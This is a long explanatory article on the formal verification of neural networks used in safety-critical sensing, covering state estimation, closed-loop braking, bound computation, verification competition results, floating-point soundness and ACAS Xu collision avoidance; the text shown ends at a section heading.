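# Formal verification of neural networks in safety-critical sensing: what can be proved about systems that run over time, and at what cost

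## A learned sensor inside an estimator, and what a guarantee about it can say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program or machine can and cannot do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the usual setup, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it does not, the verifier typically provides a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property.

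This method is awkward to apply to neural networks. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. Engineers do not write the rule that the network ends up computing, so they cannot check that rule by reading it. Yet neural networks now interpret camera images and other sensor data in cars and aircraft, where a wrong reading can kill people.

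Neural networks in safety-critical sensing rarely work alone. A perception network turns raw sensor data, such as an image, into a detection or a measurement. A state estimator combines successive measurements with a model of how things move to estimate quantities such as position and speed. The estimate often determines an action, which changes what the sensor records next. A proof may cover one step of this process or all of it.

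### From an image to the brakes

In an example with invented figures, a car approaches a stopped obstacle while its camera takes 20 images a second. The perception network estimates from the latest image that the obstacle is 43 metres away. Individual readings are noisy, and a single reading doesn't give the car's speed, so each reading goes to a Kalman filter, the standard state estimator for linear motion with Gaussian noise.

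The filter carries two things from step to step: an estimate sₖ of the state, here distance and closing speed, and a covariance matrix Pₖ, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. It rests on two assumptions. The true state at step k equals a matrix F times the true state at step k−1, plus a random disturbance with mean zero and covariance Q. The measurement zₖ equals a matrix H times the true state, plus noise with mean zero and covariance R. For the car, F says that the distance shrinks by speed times 0.05 seconds while the speed stays the same, and H picks the distance out of the state. In the notation of *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020), each step starts with a prediction, marked by hats:

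ŝₖ = F sₖ₋₁  and  P̂ₖ = F Pₖ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q

The superscript T stands for the transpose of a matrix. Then the measurement arrives and the filter computes

yₖ = zₖ − H ŝₖ,  Sₖ = H P̂ₖ Hᵀ + R,  Kₖ = P̂ₖ Hᵀ Sₖ⁻¹

and corrects the prediction:

sₖ = ŝₖ + Kₖ yₖ  and  Pₖ = (I − Kₖ H) P̂ₖ

Here yₖ is the innovation, the gap between the measurement and the filter's prediction; Sₖ is the covariance of that gap; Kₖ is the Kalman gain, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement; and I is the identity matrix.

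Suppose the previous estimate was 41 metres at 20 metres per second. The prediction is then 40 metres. If the predicted distance has variance 4 and the camera's readings have variance 12, a reading of 43 gives an innovation of 3, an innovation variance of 16 and a gain of one quarter for the distance. The corrected estimate is 40.75 metres, with variance 3. The braking controller acts on that figure, not on the 43. (Once the brakes bite, the prediction needs a further term for the known deceleration.)

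So the filter dilutes a single bad reading, but it does much less against a persistent error. If every reading is 3 metres too long, the gain stays at one quarter and speed is ignored, the estimate contains nine tenths of the error after eight steps. A network misled by low sun will tend to err in the same direction image after image, which violates the assumption that the noise has mean zero. The filter's stated uncertainty is the same whether the network's outputs are good or bad, because zₖ does not appear in the formulas for Pₖ and Kₖ, and R is chosen beforehand.

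### Three objects of proof

The smallest object is a single network, with one input and one output. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, define a problem for the competing tools as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The two conditions together are the specification, the exact statement to prove. For a network f that scores an image patch as "vehicle" or "empty", and a known image x\* of a vehicle, a typical one is:

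for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε,  f(x)\_vehicle − f(x)\_empty ≥ 0

In words, no change to the image up to size ε stops the network from detecting the vehicle. The statement does not include time or anything that happens to the output afterwards.

When an estimator runs over a sequence, its past estimates influence which measurement it uses next. In the aerial vehicle tracker of *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, the perception networks supply a set of candidate positions at each step, and the filter takes the one nearest to its prediction. A missed detection therefore shifts the next prediction, and may make a neighbouring car the nearest candidate even if the networks process the next image correctly. The verification model treats each pair (sₖ, Pₖ) as a node with one branch for every candidate measurement, so a run of the tracker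 is a path through a tree. A specification in this style requires that, between two given steps, no set of image alterations with a combined size of θ or less moves the estimate further than a stated distance from the path it would otherwise have taken. The estimate is assumed to have no effect on the scene.

In a closed loop the scene changes too. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of such a loop as a single map. With slightly altered letters it is

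next state = s + (m(s) + B u(h(s, ξ)) + e) δ

where s is the current state, m(s) its motion without control, h the camera, ξ the conditions that affect the image (lighting, weather), u the network that turns the image into an action, B the matrix through which the action enters the motion, e a disturbance and δ the length of the step. The output of u alters s, and s determines the next image.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a compact emergency-braking benchmark. Its state is the distance d to a stopped obstacle and the car's speed v. Each step lasts δ = 0.05 seconds and changes d to d − vδ and v to v − aδ, where the deceleration a depends on the network's output. The car must stop before d reaches zero. More precisely, for every allowed start and every image the camera may deliver on the way, there must be a step t no later than T at which the car has stopped, and d must be positive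 at every step up to t. T is the horizon, the number of steps the guarantee covers.

The benchmark allows starting states with d from 0 to 60 and v from 0 to 30. No controller can keep a car safe if it starts at full speed with no distance left, so a single yes-or-no answer for the whole set would be useless. Verifiers for closed loops usually divide the starting states into cells and label each one verified (proved safe), falsified (shown to contain a failure) or unresolved.

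A proof about one of these objects does not carry over to another. A network can be stable around every known image and still slightly overestimate distances, which may be enough to make the car hit the obstacle. Conversely, a loop may be safe even though its network has known misclassifications, if they occur only where the safety margin is large enough to absorb them.

### What a verifier computes

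Chen and Sankaranarayanan's *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the underlying problem as checking whether a given model, started from a given set of initial states, will reach a given set of unsafe states. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. If it contains no unsafe state at any time up to the horizon, the system is safe over that period. For systems that mix continuous motion with switching, the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every instance.

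Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and is easier to handle than the exact set. Suppose the car starts with a distance between 40 and 41 metres and a speed between 19 and 20 metres per second, and the verifier has shown that the network brakes at between 6 and 8 metres per second squared. After one step, the distance lies between 39 and 40.05 metres and the speed between 18.6 and 19.7 metres per second. This box contains every state the car can reach in that step, but also some it can't. For example, only a car that started at 20 metres per second can get down to 39 metres, and it would still be moving at 19.6 or more, so no car can reach the corner with distance 39 and speed 18.6. The next step has to start from the whole box, including the unreachable states, so the excess builds up over the horizon. If the box contains no unsafe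 states, neither does the exact set, but if it contains some, the car may or may not be able to reach them.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it decides every property it accepts. A procedure that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) mentions the opposite case, a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none. That search is complete but not sound under the paper's definition, by which a complete verifier confirms every true property. Real tools make these claims within limits. The developers of PyRAT, one of the competition's entrants, claim that its output bounds are always sound over-approximations, but claim completeness only for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive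 and zero otherwise. Soundness is essential for safety, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Kaulen and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

### Why "correct for every real image" is not a formula

Some networks have inputs with a plain meaning. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, receive quantities such as the position of an intruding aircraft, and one can write constraints on such numbers directly. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, set this against the camera of a self-driving car that must detect all pedestrians. The formula needs a set to range over, namely all images that contain pedestrians, and nobody has an exact description of how a pedestrian looks from every angle and in all weathers. The set of all pixel arrays is easy to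 define, but few of those arrays make sense as pictures of anything. The output side has the same hole. To say that the network found everyone, the formula must already contain where everyone is, and a procedure that could extract this from any image without error would itself be the perfect detector. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote down what remains with the gaps showing:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

That is, for every x in a set nobody can define, some property nobody can state holds of the network's output.

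One response is to place the requirement on the whole closed loop instead of on perception. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, takes this approach and describes a formal specification for perception as extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. A requirement such as "the car stops in time" can be written as a formula about distances and speeds. But because the car acts on camera images, a proof still needs some account of which images can occur. Researchers have supplied that account in two main ways.

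The older way is to use a perturbation set, which contains an image with a known label and every altered version of it up to some limit. The limit is usually on pixel values, as in the ε above. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, objected that such a limit fits natural variation badly. By the usual measure, a brightened version of a handwritten digit was 17.16 from the original and a version with random noise was 16.02 from it, so a limit large enough to include the brightened version also allows noise that may make the digit ambiguous. They instead verified against shifts and changes of scale, brightness and contrast. With either kind of set, a proof shows that the answer is stable around labelled images, but it doesn't cover images far from them.

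The other way is to use a perception surrogate, a mathematical model that stands in for the real sensor and scene. Because the surrogate generates each image from a known state, the correct answer for that image is also known. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) specified an idealised road and a camera with a variable sideways offset and viewing angle. They required the network's error to stay at or below a threshold Δ for every image the camera could take from any position in range, which is a claim of correctness and not merely of stability. Cameras viewing realistic scenes are too hard to specify this way, so *Generate and Verify* (2020) used a learned image generator instead to check a network that estimates the distance to a lane marker. As the paper acknowledges, this adds an empirical element to the proof. Later work by Akinwande and colleagues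 still starts from the observation that a camera has no closed-form description.

A proof can also rely on a perception contract, which is a stated limit on the perception error that, if met, is enough for the rest of the system to be safe. As *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) notes, the closed-loop proof then assumes the limit is met, so it does not show that the network meets it.

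### Proofs, statistical bounds and tests

A proof covers every input that the specification allows, usually infinitely many, whereas a statistical bound covers a stated share of cases. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) contrast checking all behaviours with methods that check a fraction 1 − δ of them, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. Conformal prediction, for instance, turns errors measured on held-out data into a bound C such that Prob(error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ. This bound holds if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out data, so it does not cover driving in fog if those data were collected in sunshine.

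Testing covers only the cases tried. A single failure refutes the claim that there are none, but many successes can still leave room for frequent errors. Suppose a network handles 1,000 test images without an error. If those images were independent samples of what the car will encounter, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent. At 20 images a second, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean an error about every 17 seconds.

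Proofs do not simply outrank the other two, however, because a road test involves the actual camera and the actual road, while every proof is about a model and holds for the real system only if the model's assumptions do. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state that the deployed system satisfies a guarantee if the model satisfies it and the assumptions that tie the model to the world are true. Verifiers establish the first condition. The second is empirical, and the literature is often vague about it. Li and colleagues counted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, and found that the assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified and those about the neural networks were rarely stated at all.

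The main assumption in the braking benchmark is that the camera's images are ones a second neural network can generate. This network produces an image from the distance and four other numbers, each at most 0.01 in magnitude and redrawn at every step. A proof there covers the images the network can produce within those ranges and does not apply if a real camera delivers something else.

Even the network being verified is a model of the deployed one. Verifiers generally treat its arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds, and its result can depend on the precision and order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for the exact network may not be sound for the deployed one.

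## Verifying a single network: how it is done and what it costs

Most tools that verify single networks start by computing bounds on what the network can output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into parts and computes bounds for each part. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works.

### A two-neuron example

The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

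and the specification requires f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. Anyone who draws the graph can see that this is true: f is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Nobody can draw the graph of a function with thousands of inputs, though, so a verifier has to get there by calculation.

The cheapest calculation is interval arithmetic, which pushes a range of values through the network one operation at a time:

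x ∈ [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) ∈ [0, 1]

x − 0.5 ∈ [−1.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) ∈ [0, 0.5]

f(x) ∈ [0 − 2·0.5, 1 − 2·0] = [−1, 1]

The upper bound of 1 is too high to prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, because f cannot reach 1. Reaching 1 would require both ReLU(x) = 1, which means x = 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which means x ≤ 0.5. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

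Linear bounds keep x in the calculation. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU stays below the straight line that joins its two end points, and above every line αz with α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the first neuron l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The other neuron enters f with a minus sign, so an upper bound on f needs a lower bound on that neuron, namely α(x − 0.5). Together they give

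f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

A straight line is highest at one end of the range, so the bound here is 1 − α if α is at most 0.25, and 3α otherwise. Choosing α = 1 gives a bound of 3, which is worse than interval arithmetic. The best choice is α = 0.25, where the line is flat and the bound is 0.75. This is still above 0.6, and no other α lowers it, because the slack comes from the first neuron. At x = 0.5, the upper line allows ReLU(x) to be 0.75 when it is 0.5.

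Splitting the range at x = 0 removes that slack. On the left half neither neuron ever receives a positive input, so f(x) = 0. On the right half ReLU(x) is simply x, while x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and so

f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.5, the true maximum. The two halves cover the whole range, which proves the property.

This procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds and, where they cannot decide the problem, splits it into smaller problems on which the bounds are tighter. Bounds that take less computation need more splits. Interval arithmetic still gives a bound of 1 on the right half, and a verifier that kept halving every undecided piece would need five cuts, leaving six pieces, the smallest one sixteenth wide. If the specification had been f(x) ≤ 0.4, splitting could not have proved it, because it is false at inputs such as x = 0.5.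 The verifier would have had to find such an input, which is why many tools search for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

In a deeper network, a common method is to work backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with the line that the bound requires, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, works this way. Its developers say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it tunes the linear bounds by gradient ascent, runs on graphics processors and feeds each split back into the bounds. Other entrants, including CORA and PyRAT, carry sets called zonotopes forward through the network. A zonotope is a kind of skewed box that retains linear relations between neurons, which an ordinary box loses.

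The 2026 results give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This comparison somewhat understates what plain linear bounds can prove, because the proposers of several benchmarks had already removed the instances that such bounds could prove, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

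### Why the cost can explode

A ReLU neuron is undecided if the bounds on its input include both negative and positive values. Once a verifier fixes the neuron as on or off, it is linear. If the verifier fixes every undecided neuron, the whole network is linear on that piece of the input range, and standard methods solve the remaining problem quickly. But k undecided neurons have 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. The example has two neurons and four combinations, one of which is impossible because any x that switches on the second neuron also switches on the first.

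Branch and bound visits only the combinations that its bounds cannot rule out, so the number it visits depends heavily on how tight the bounds are and how many neurons are undecided. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided neurons by rewriting a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more of them, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the function itself.

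Even a better algorithm probably cannot avoid the explosion in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, including 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each.

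The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses this translation, and its networks are simple enough to reconstruct. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the sum x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ counts the true terms, and ReLU(1 − sum) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Let the first output be 1 minus the total of these ReLU terms over all clauses, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. This assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The two-neuron function f from the example can enforce that, since between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Let the second output be f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … over all variables, and require it to be at most 0. With c clauses and v variables, this takes c + 2v hidden neurons, the same number as in the benchmark. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for all 3-SAT problems. Nobody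 has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and particular instances may be easy. The benchmark's 100 formulas have up to 100 variables each, and so up to about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Four tools in the 2026 competition decided all of them within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per formula.

### What completeness promises under a time limit

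Completeness guarantees an answer only if the tool has unlimited time and memory. If it runs out of time, the property may be true or false, and the user can't tell how much longer the tool would have needed to decide.

This happens even with networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen took six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5 percent) ended without an answer, and the rate for individual networks ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 percent. Verification timed out least often for the two networks trained to withstand the largest pixel changes, but proofs about them are of limited use because they classified only about 58 percent of unaltered images correctly. The same designs trained for changes a quarter as large classified 84 and 85 percent correctly.

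An image benchmark typically allows 100 seconds to prove that small changes to one image won't change the network's answer. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 2,000 new ones in that time. Engineers therefore have to do the proofs in advance, around a selection of known images.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The July 2026 edition had thirteen tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Participants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track, and in 2026 they moved seven of the previous year's nine extended benchmarks there, including an object detector, vision transformers and traffic-sign classifiers.

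The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams choose from three machines, one with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and two with a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with an A10G graphics processor, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. In the regular track, the limits range from 20 seconds per property for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG16, a large image classifier. Tools get no bonus for speed. The regular track allowed each tool about 132 hours in total.

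α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94 percent, where "solved" means a correct proof or a valid counterexample. Vibecheck followed with 92 percent, PyRAT with 79 and NeuralSAT with 78. These shares flatter the tools a little, because almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Without them the winner's share is 91 percent. Its developers also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, in some cases with partners, and teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks, a practice that the organisers want to reduce.

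Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 199 come from six benchmarks of image classifiers, a concentration that matters for sensing. The table shows its results on four of those six and, for comparison, on three other benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
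| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
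| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone predicts little about how hard a network is to verify. The winning tool had no trouble with VGG16, the largest network in the table, and the most trouble with the transformers, which are among the smallest. The choice of properties partly explains this. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which should leave most neurons fixed as active or inactive, whereas the proposers of the transformer benchmark removed the easy instances. The number of inputs also matters. The taxiing controller has only four because an image generator precedes it, and nine tools solved its whole benchmark.

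The tools did worst on the traffic-sign classifiers. These networks' weights or activations take only the values +1 and −1, which suits cheap hardware, and the tools had to determine whether the classification stays the same under pixel changes of size 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. No tool proved any instance in the 480 seconds allowed. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, and the other ten tools solved nothing. Kaulen's classifiers were also hard because he deliberately included properties on which α,β-CROWN had already failed. The best result there was 38 out of 60.

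All of this concerns a single pass through a network. ARCH-COMP is a competition with a category for closed loops that contain neural networks, and Sasaki, reporting on its 2026 round, describes the two contests as complementary. In a closed loop, the verifier has to repeat such work over many time steps, which adds difficulties of its own.

### Object detectors and attention layers

An object detector is harder to specify than a classifier because it outputs many boxes at once. The competition's detector is a version of YOLOv2, a well-known design, with a much smaller network in place of its main part. It divides images of 52 by 52 pixels into 169 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, each with a position, a confidence score and a class. The specification holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a threshold.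 α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT for 64 each. SuperSimple proved it for 8, so splitting matters here too.

That is a good result, but the specification is too weak for a tracker or a braking system. It requires the object to remain detected but allows false boxes elsewhere in the image, and a filter may pick one of those as its next measurement. The images are also tiny compared with those from a vehicle's camera, and the detector had been trained to handle such perturbations.

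Attention layers are the main component of transformers, the design behind many current vision systems. They weigh each part of an image against the others by multiplying computed quantities and normalising the results. Both operations are curved, so a verifier can't make them linear by fixing a few neurons as on or off. Verifying them requires other ways to bound the operations and split the problem. The benchmark's two transformers have two and three layers, with three attention heads each. Their proposers kept them this small because verification is difficult, and also replaced the usual normalisation layer with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. The specification allows each colour value to change by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided after 100 seconds each.

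Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This would be a remarkable advance if confirmed, but the benchmark is badly suited to confirming it because its proposers removed nearly all instances with findable counterexamples. They warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. On a different benchmark, the organisers penalised ACT on seven of the eight instances for which other tools had found counterexamples. It is safer to count the 77 disputed instances as open.

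### Wrong answers

In most cases the organisers don't know the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, because the organisers can easily check its claim by running the network on the supposed counterexample and looking at the output. They can't check a false claim of proof this way, so a tool that makes one loses points only if a competitor happens to find a valid counterexample.

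Even under this lenient rule, eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply valid counterexamples in the regular track of 2026. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, accounts for 955 of the 1,135 cases. Its developer attributes these 955 at least partly to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 instances and got 86 wrong, and the penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

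The winner's one penalty came from SoundnessBench, a benchmark that the winner's own developers designed to catch unsound tools. They planted counterexamples to some of its specifications where standard searches rarely find them. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on the same benchmark.

Some results the organisers count as "verified" may not be proofs. SobolBox samples the network and optimises from the most promising points, so its ranges may miss extreme outputs. Its developer calls its positive answers high-confidence but unsound. NNV and n2v include methods based on conformal prediction, which give only a statistical guarantee, for networks too large for their exact methods.

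Vibecheck placed second, with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The clean record is encouraging, but passing these tests does not rule out errors on other problems. Anyone relying on one of its proofs would have to trust a large program written by a language model or find a way to check the proof independently.

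### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Rounding can invalidate a proof even if the verifier has no bugs. The deployed network introduces rounding errors, and so does the verifier, because it computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic. A bound that comes out as 0.5999999 may really be slightly above 0.6.

Neither matters in the example, because the proved bound is 0.5, the requirement is 0.6, and one operation in single precision introduces a relative error of at most about 6 in 100 million. But a network with large intermediate values can have far larger errors, and many properties hold only by a small margin. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an adversary can exploit these errors. They searched systematically for inputs on which a trained network violates a robustness claim that a complete verifier had declared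 proved, and they constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. The later proof by Szász and colleagues about deployed networks establishes the same problem theoretically.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that the errors can only loosen the result. This takes extra care and time, and the fast routines of graphics processors don't readily support it. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for computations on ordinary processors, although the tool also uses graphics processors to handle large networks.

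Rounding in the deployed network is harder to handle because it depends on the machine, the software version and the order of additions. One approach is to widen the bounds until they cover any order of operations, but the verifier can then prove less. Another is to specify the software and hardware. To settle disputes over counterexamples, the competition's organisers have since 2026 evaluated each one with a particular version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor.

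They changed the rules at the same time, because the old ones could contradict themselves. Suppose a specification requires f(x) ≤ 0.50001, which the two-neuron network satisfies. If the judges accept violations within a tolerance of 0.0001, then x = 0.5, with an output of 0.5, passes as a counterexample, and they have to accept both the proof and the counterexample. Under the new rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. An output that violates the specification only within the tolerance still earns its tool full points, but it can no longer make another tool's proof count as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

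### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron example, the proof would only need to give the split at x = 0 and the value α = 0.5 for the second neuron on the right half. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover the range, that the chosen line lies below the ReLU, and that the resulting bound is 0.5. It could do this with exact fractions, and the check would be valid however the verifier found the split, even if the verifier's code had bugs.

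Branch-and-bound proofs can become very long for large networks because they have to justify every piece of the final division. If the search needed a million pieces, the proof has a million parts. A false property always has a short refutation, since one counterexample is enough, but no known form of proof is short for every true property. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory are right, no such form exists.

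Using the result inside an interactive theorem prover would allow a proof about a network to become one step in a proof about a whole vehicle. Such provers, which include Lean and Rocq, are programs in which people build proofs that a small trusted core then checks. In a talk, Daggitt (2026) said that the obvious approach, writing the network as a function in the prover and calling an external verifier when needed, doesn't work in practice. Writing down the network may crash the prover, because even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, and PyTorch, the library in which many developers build them, has more than 3,500 types of operator.

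Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal. Until then, when a tool reports that a property holds, the competition's only evidence is that no other tool has found a counterexample. Checkable proofs would remove the need to trust the verifier's code and its rounding. They would cover the deployed network's rounding only if they prove a statement about that network's actual arithmetic.

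## Aircraft collision avoidance: network properties proved, closed loop found unsafe

Since 2017, researchers have tested verifiers on 45 small neural networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. They have proved many properties of the individual networks, but have also found encounters in which an aircraft following the networks' advice collides with another.

Large airliners carry TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision. ACAS X is its planned successor, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and computed a score for every action in every situation. The table of scores is too large for aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw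 output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version of the horizontal ACAS Xu table about 180 times smaller takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

The 45 networks compress that table to less than 3 megabytes. The system has seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance from the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) to the intruder (the other aircraft)
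- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- τ, the time until the two lose their vertical separation, which is 0 if they fly at the same altitude
- the previous advisory

Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values of τ. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and uses the other five inputs to compute a score for every advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

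### Ten properties of the networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with their solver, Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear problems and splits on a ReLU neuron only when necessary. The hours below are totals for all networks with the listed outcome or outcomes.

| | Requirement | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
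| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: advise a turn | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
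| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away after "strong left": clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Simulations had already given some indication of this error.

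Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers. It periodically measured and corrected its accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. The ACAS Xu networks are still used as a benchmark, and tools have become much faster. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu instances, or about six hours in total.

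### Searching backward from the collision

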